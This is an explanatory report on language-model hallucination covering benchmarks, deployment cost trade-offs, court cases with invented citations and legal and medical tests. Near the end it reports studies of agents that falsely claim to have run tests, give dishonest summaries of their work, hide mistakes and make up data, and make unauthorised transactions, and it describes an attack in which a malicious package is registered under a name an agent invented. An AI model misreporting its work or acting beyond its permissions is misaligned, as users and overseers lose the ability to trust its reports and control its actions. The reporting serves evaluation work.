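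Kirichenko and colleagues examined reinforcement learning separately by testing versions of the open model Tülu 3 saved after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved during the early stages, except on questions with missing context. Abstention then fell after the last stage, which was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Tülu 3 went through the full training sequence, so completing that sequence doesn't always prevent a drop in abstention.

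### Longer answers

One reason OpenAI gives for o3's PersonQA results is that the model makes more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong. This is consistent with o3 giving both more correct answers and more false ones than o1. But it doesn't explain why o4-mini gave fewer correct answers than o1 and three times as many false ones. OpenAI attributes that result to o4-mini's smaller size, since small models know less.

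Answer length could also explain part of o3's low score on documents, because a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer fail. If o3 and GPT-4.1 make unsupported claims at the same rate, the errors are independent, and answers fail for no other reason, o3's answers would need only about 29% more claims than GPT-4.1's to explain the nine-point gap, which is quite plausible. To explain the gap with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same way, they would need about 2.8 times as many claims as Flash's, which is much less plausible. Testers could check by counting the claims in each model's answers, or by asking every model for the same number of claims.

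### Steps that go beyond the source

Intermediate steps can also introduce an assumption that the source doesn't contain. Song and colleagues give an example based on a competition problem in which someone erases one of several consecutive whole numbers from a blackboard, leaving numbers with an average of 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers begin with 1, which makes the answer 7. Without that condition, other answers are possible. Given the problem without it, a model with ordinary reinforcement training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its algebra was correct, since erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 does give that average, but the question doesn't specify how many numbers there are. The model trained on some unanswerable problems recognised that it had too little information.

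The same thing could happen in a summary, for example if a model reasons that a factory fire caused a fall in revenue and then presents the connection as fact. This would fit Vectara's finding that several strong reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10% when summarising documents. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) cites a closer comparison, also by Vectara, in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base. But a higher rate doesn't show how the errors arose. To test this explanation, researchers would have to check whether each unsupported claim in a summary first appeared in the model's written reasoning.

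### HalluWorld's artificial worlds

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) avoid several of these problems by applying their earlier definition of hallucination to artificial worlds in which software records every fact. Answers are short and have a fixed format, so length can't explain the errors, and a program grades the answers without a judge model.

The benchmark has three parts. The first has 839 questions about small grid worlds with rooms, keys, floods and fires. In one level, a ball can put out a fire only if it is wet, so the model has to keep track of which ball is wet. Some levels include notice boards with false information. The second part has 350 questions about chess positions, such as whether White can capture a particular pawn. The third has 529 questions about long records of a software agent's work at a computer terminal. This part is the closest of the three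 to answering from a supplied document. Some of its questions test whether a model recognises that the record doesn't establish an answer.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two leading models from the first half of 2026, at several reasoning settings. The table gives hallucination rates as a share of answers.

| Model and reasoning setting | Grid, all questions | Grid, cause and effect | Chess | Terminal, all questions | Terminal, limits of the evidence |
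|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 4.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% | 13.6% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 5.0% | 25.3% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 4.8% | 24.7% | – | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, none | 7.2% | 19.7% | 39.7% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 7.7% | 24.0% | 19.8% | 17.8% | 36.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, maximum | 8.1% | 27.1% | – | 13.8% | 35.6% |

Reasoning cut GPT-5.5's error rate on yes-or-no questions about the current chess board from 47%, about what guessing would produce, to almost zero. These questions resemble the calculations that reasoning training targets, because the answer can be worked out from the board and the rules alone. Many people would call the mistakes reasoning errors rather than hallucinations, so the chess results provide little evidence about invented facts.

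On the terminal records, reasoning cut GPT-5.5's error rate by about three quarters and Sonnet's by about a third. This is good evidence against the idea that reasoning generally makes models stray from their sources. The size of the improvement is less certain because models without reasoning could write only 256 tokens, while reasoning models could write up to 16,384. Liu and colleagues warn that this difference probably exaggerates the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions, which could favour GPT-5.5 over Sonnet but shouldn't much affect comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning.

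In the grid worlds, more reasoning brought no overall benefit. It made Sonnet worse at predicting causes and effects at every setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 also got worse on these questions, going from 20.1% to 25.2%. Both Claude models became slightly better at reading what was directly in front of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that careful reading can settle a question about the present, while predicting several steps ahead gives a model more chances to invent a state of the world and build on it. That is plausible, but they didn't trace individual errors through the written reasoning. The harm seems specific to some models and tasks, since reasoning hardly changed GPT-5.5's rate on cause and effect, and Sonnet got better at causal questions on the terminal records.

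Seeing the results of actions helped some models more reliably. In a separate grid experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models questions during a series of moves, then asked again about the same states without the record of those moves. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 27.4% with the record and 40.7% without it. Five of the 12 models did significantly better with the record, and none did significantly worse.

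### Whether the gap has narrowed

Newer reasoning models are often much better grounded than o3, but progress hasn't been steady. In the FACTS document test, GPT-5 scored 33 points higher than o3, but the later GPT-5.1 dropped to 50.0%. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it was much better at answering questions from memory and with search.

HalluWorld suggests that the leading models of early 2026 can use reasoning to read evidence accurately but still struggle to recognise when the evidence is insufficient. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 23.1% of the terminal questions about the limits of the evidence and on no more than 2.8% of any other kind. The results support the conclusion that reasoning has not solved this problem, but not Liu and colleagues' stronger conclusion that reasoning interferes with abstention. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse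 on the questions about the limits of the evidence at three of its four reasoning settings than with no reasoning, but there are only a little over 100 such questions, so the drop from no reasoning to medium amounts to about four answers. GPT-5.5 did best at the high setting, and Sonnet improved at every setting.

Other tests also give mixed results. In HalluHard's legal conversations, reasoning helped GPT-5.2 but not Opus 4.5. In PhantomBench, the reasoning models did worse overall, although GPT-OSS 20B improved with more reasoning.

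### Which claims hold

FACTS and AA-Omniscience provide clear evidence that reasoning skill doesn't guarantee grounding. Both include models that are good at difficult problems but poor at sticking to a document or admitting when they don't know an answer.

Reasoning training can also make models less likely to abstain from answering. The Tülu 3 results and those of Song and colleagues are good evidence of this because they compare the same model before and after training. However, those models have 70 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2025 or earlier. Developers can avoid much of this effect by including unanswerable problems in the training.

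The effect of reasoning on accuracy varies by task, so the claim that reasoning causes hallucination is too general. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 more accurate about terminal records, but it made Sonnet less accurate about causes and effects in a grid. It is still unclear whether reasoning makes current models add unsupported claims to summaries. A tester could find out by having the same model summarise the same documents with reasoning on and off, keeping the number of claims equal, and checking each claim against the text.

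## What the measurements mean for deployment

A hospital choosing a language model can't use a leaderboard to predict how often the model will be wrong in use, because hospital staff will ask different questions from those in the benchmark. Published scores can narrow the list of models worth trying. After that, the hospital has to work out how much harm a wrong answer would do and test the remaining models on its own questions.

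### Matching the test to the product

The most useful benchmark is one in which the model gets its facts from the same place as it will in the product.

| Where the product gets its facts | Example | Closest tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | A general assistant without search | AA-Omniscience, FACTS Parametric |
| Web search | A research assistant that cites its sources | FACTS Search, HalluHard with search |
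| A supplied document | A tool that summarises contracts | FACTS Grounding, Vectara's leaderboard, RefusalBench |
| Files and software that the model can change | A coding or legal agent | Harvey LAB-AA, tests of false reports about completed work |

A good score in one row is only weak evidence of a good score in another, as o3's low document score in FACTS showed. Some products belong in two rows. A shopping assistant may take prices from a database but describe products from memory, so its developer should test it on both tasks.

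### One model, two uses

Suppose a hospital wants to use the same model in two products. One is a general assistant that staff ask about things like formatting a spreadsheet. The other looks up drug doses in the formulary, the hospital's approved reference on medicines. Testers ask each product 1,000 real staff questions at three levels of caution, and the two products happen to get the same results.

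The table assigns a penalty of 1 when the model abstains, because someone then has to look the answer up. A wrong answer from the general assistant has a penalty of 3, because someone wastes a few minutes before noticing it. For the dose lookup, the hospital initially assumes a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer.

| Setting | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Total cost, general assistant | Total cost, dose lookup |
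|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 920 | 60 | 20 | **200** | 6,020 |
| Medium | 820 | 20 | 160 | 220 | 2,160 |
| Strict | 596 | 4 | 400 | 412 | **800** |
| No model | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The lenient setting is best for the general assistant and worst for doses. If an error is c times as bad as an abstention, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/c. This threshold is about 67% for the general assistant and 99% for doses.

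The hospital may well have underestimated the harm of a wrong dose. Compared with using no model, the strict setting saves 600 lookups and causes four errors, so it is worthwhile only if an error does less harm than 150 lookups. A wrong dose could easily do more, in which case the model shouldn't state doses at all, though it could still find the right formulary entry for a nurse to read.

Four errors are also too few for a precise estimate. The expected number in a repeat of the test with new questions could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten. With ten errors, the strict setting would cost 1,400, more than using no model. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the hospital would need about 3,000 answers with no errors.

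The test questions should include misspelled drug names, doses that changed recently and drugs missing from the formulary, because tidy questions alone would make the product look safer than it is. Pharmacists would have to write the reference answers. The hospital should also repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model.

### Error rates that developers report

Developers can test models on prompts like those their users send. They publish some of the results in system cards, the safety testing reports that accompany new models. According to the website AIgazine, OpenAI used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations for its GPT-5.2 card, and a judge with web access graded the answers.

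| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The 0.8% and the 5.8% describe the same model, but the 5.8% is more useful to someone who acts on whole answers. A service that gave 100,000 such answers a day would give about 5,800 with a major error. Both percentages are averages over a wide mix of requests, so a hospital whose staff ask mostly about rare drugs should expect a different rate.

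OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder test for a newer model. It uses ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI measures how often the new model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

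OpenAI's choice of conversations also affects the comparison. A test built from a model's own errors puts that model at a disadvantage, as with the question filter in FACTS Search. If some of the flagged conversations came from Sol, this could explain part of Astra's lead. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably contains few of the subtle mistakes that are most likely to mislead someone.

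Anthropic separates errors about the world from errors about the model's input. Hugo Bowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, calls these "factual hallucinations" and "input hallucinations", which roughly matches the division between factuality and grounding. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but the hospital would need the numbers of wrong answers and abstentions to use that improvement in its cost table.

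### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the best public record of hallucinations that caused harm, because a judge who finds an invented case usually writes about it. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, typically fake citations. The counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and from the company Vaquill, which checked the database in October 2026.

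| Date | Cases | Cases added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States. The total is still rising quickly, but it grew at the same pace in the last two periods, so the latest counts aren't evidence that the problem is accelerating. It still could be, because the pace also depends on how quickly Charlotin hears about decisions and adds them.

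The database can't give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. It leaves out invented cases that no court noticed or that lawyers removed before filing. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

A New York trademark case shows how serious the consequences of an error can be. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. The judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

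### Legal research tools and Harvey LAB-AA

Specialised legal tools retrieve real cases before they answer, which should prevent many reference failures. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested whether leading tools lived up to their providers' claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that they found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. If these rates apply to each answer and errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has an 84% chance of at least one hallucination with the best tool and a 98% chance with the worst. These rates give a law firm reason to test a product, but they may not reflect its current performance because the tools have probably changed since the study.

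Lawyers also use agents to prepare whole documents, and the legal AI company Harvey built a benchmark for this work. LawNext describes one example task about a fictional $458 million acquisition. The agent has to review eight contracts and other documents, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. It gets credit only if it meets all 57 grading criteria.

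Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 areas of law. Three judge models grade each criterion, and a task's score is the share of judges that pass the work on every criterion. Version 1.1 adds a check of the work against the source documents. A single material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero. Minor errors don't affect the score. The table shows five of the 15 highest-ranked entries in early December 2026.

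| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Meta's Muse Spark met more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15, but it also had the most material hallucinations, an average of five for every three tasks. Its memos would look the most complete to a partner who compared them with a checklist. Astra for Law, OpenAI's legal model, met slightly fewer criteria and had about one material hallucination for every 30 tasks.

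Hallucinations explain very little of Astra for Law's low score. They affected at most about 4% of its tasks, yet it lost 79% of the available credit, nearly all of it for missing at least one criterion. A model that misses 5.6% of the criteria would miss about three of the 57 in the acquisition example. A firm that uses this model should spend more of its review time looking for omissions than for hallucinations. With only 120 tasks, the score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is only weak evidence that it is the better model. The hallucination counts may also be too low, because automated checks of long documents often miss subtle errors.

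### Medical answers

OpenAI tests models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and on HealthBench Professional, which covers how clinicians use chatbots. On the professional version, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without this adjustment, Astra scored 68.2.

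An answer can lose points for leaving out useful advice as well as for stating something false, so a score of 64.7 doesn't mean that 35% of the answers were wrong. A hospital could add a standard reminder to cover a common omission, but it couldn't do the same for an invented dose. A buyer who wants a hallucination rate would need separate counts of false claims and omissions, or a test like HalluHard that doesn't penalise omissions.

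Neither benchmark measures what clinicians do with the answers. A doctor might notice a wrong dose, or accept it and change a correct prescription. To measure this, researchers could give clinicians the same cases with and without the model, include some answers with known errors, and compare the final decisions. The result would depend on the clinicians' experience and how much time they had, as well as on the model.

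### When an agent acts on a false claim

An agent can act on an invented fact before anyone reads it. In HalluHard's coding conversations, models sometimes told users to install software packages that do not exist. An agent with permission to install software may run the install command itself. The command usually fails with an error message, but if an attacker has registered a package under the invented name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code.

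Checking that a package exists doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker's package does exist. A company can protect itself better by letting agents install only packages that its engineers have approved.

Agents also make false claims about their own work. A coding agent may report that it ran the tests when it didn't, and its user may then release faulty software. OpenAI uses coding tasks chosen to provoke such claims and measures how often models falsely report completed actions, checks, tool access or background work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, where the task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra.

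OpenAI calls this deception, but the user has the same problem whether the model is mistaken or misleading. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour in its products, so the rates should be higher than in normal use. The ratio also doesn't give the size of the risk, since "four times as often" could mean 40% against 10% or 0.4% against 0.1%.

Anthropic's models have improved on a similar measure. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

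Newer models aren't always better, though. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to the system card passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”* that OpenAI also disclosed six incidents in which its models hid mistakes and made up data.

Software can catch many of these false reports without judging the model's honesty. If an agent claims that all the tests passed, the system can rerun them and show the user the result. This works less well for claims such as "I read all eight contracts", since a log can show that the agent opened the files but not that it considered every clause.

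### The Munich ruling

A company may also be held liable for what its model writes. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich ruled that Google was directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that an overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under changing names. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the plaintiffs were two companies in the same media group, and the court's interim injunction forbids Google from repeating specific false claims about them.

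German courts had previously protected search engines from direct liability for the pages they list. The Decoder (2026) reports that the Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews, because they produce new content instead of listing and quoting sources. The court also rejected Google's argument that people can verify the answer themselves. The news agency DPA wrote that the decision could have major implications for technology companies (*German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case*, 2026).

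Google plans to appeal the decision, according to the magazine Security Management. Google also says that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate. That may be true, but the injunction concerns specific statements about companies, and a low average error rate doesn't help a business that an overview has falsely accused of fraud. A company that publishes generated answers therefore needs a quick way to correct individual claims, however good its benchmark scores are.

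The ruling comes from a regional court in one country and concerns summaries shown to the public, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a hospital's internal tool for looking up doses, or a chatbot whose user asked it to speculate.

### What warnings, citations and human review achieve

Companies often rely on users to catch the remaining errors. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can invent quotes and sources, as Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* notes. But a warning that appears with every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Even a specific warning can fail. In the New York trademark case, the judge told the lawyer that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases, but he then filed another brief citing a case that did not exist.

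Citations are useful only to someone who reads the sources, because automatic link checks don't detect whether a page supports the claim. Suppose a report has 40 citations, six of them to pages that don't support the claim, and each citation takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take two hours. Someone who checked five at random would have a 42% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Human review can fail to keep hallucinations out of court orders, where accuracy is critical. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted invented legislative text and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the court issued the draft by mistake. An appeals court later moved the case to another judge. An Oklahoma judge has also acknowledged that one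 of his orders cited two cases that ChatGPT had invented.

The lawyer in the New York case said he had found the decisions he cited through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself. The reviews either missed the 14 invented decisions or introduced some of them, so repeated checks by a model can't replace looking up each citation.

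These examples show that errors can get past professionals, but not how often, because the public seldom hears about the invented cases that reviewers catch. Studies of annotators are better evidence that checking claims is difficult, since annotators often disagree about a claim even when checking is their only task. A busy nurse or lawyer may do worse than annotators, or may do better on a familiar subject.

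Having an agent ask for approval before it acts can reduce unauthorised actions. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without a policy telling it when to stop and ask the user, and in 7.4% with one. For GPT-6 Astra, the policy lowered the rate from 6.8% to 4.3%. The test measures whether the model asks, and a real user might still approve a payment to the wrong account.

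An organisation can measure its own reviewers by planting known errors in a sample of answers, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing any they miss before anyone acts on them. The hospital could use the result in its cost table. Suppose a wrong dose costs 1,000 times as much as a lookup, and nurses compare each of the model's answers with the formulary entry beside it, which takes a tenth as long as a lookup. At the strict setting, the model gives 600 answers, four of them wrong. If the nurses catch 90% of the errors, the cost in lookups is 400 for abstentions, 60 for checking and 400 for missed errors. The total of 860 is slightly better than the 1,000 for using no model. If they catch only half, the total is 2,460, and the hospital would do better without the model.
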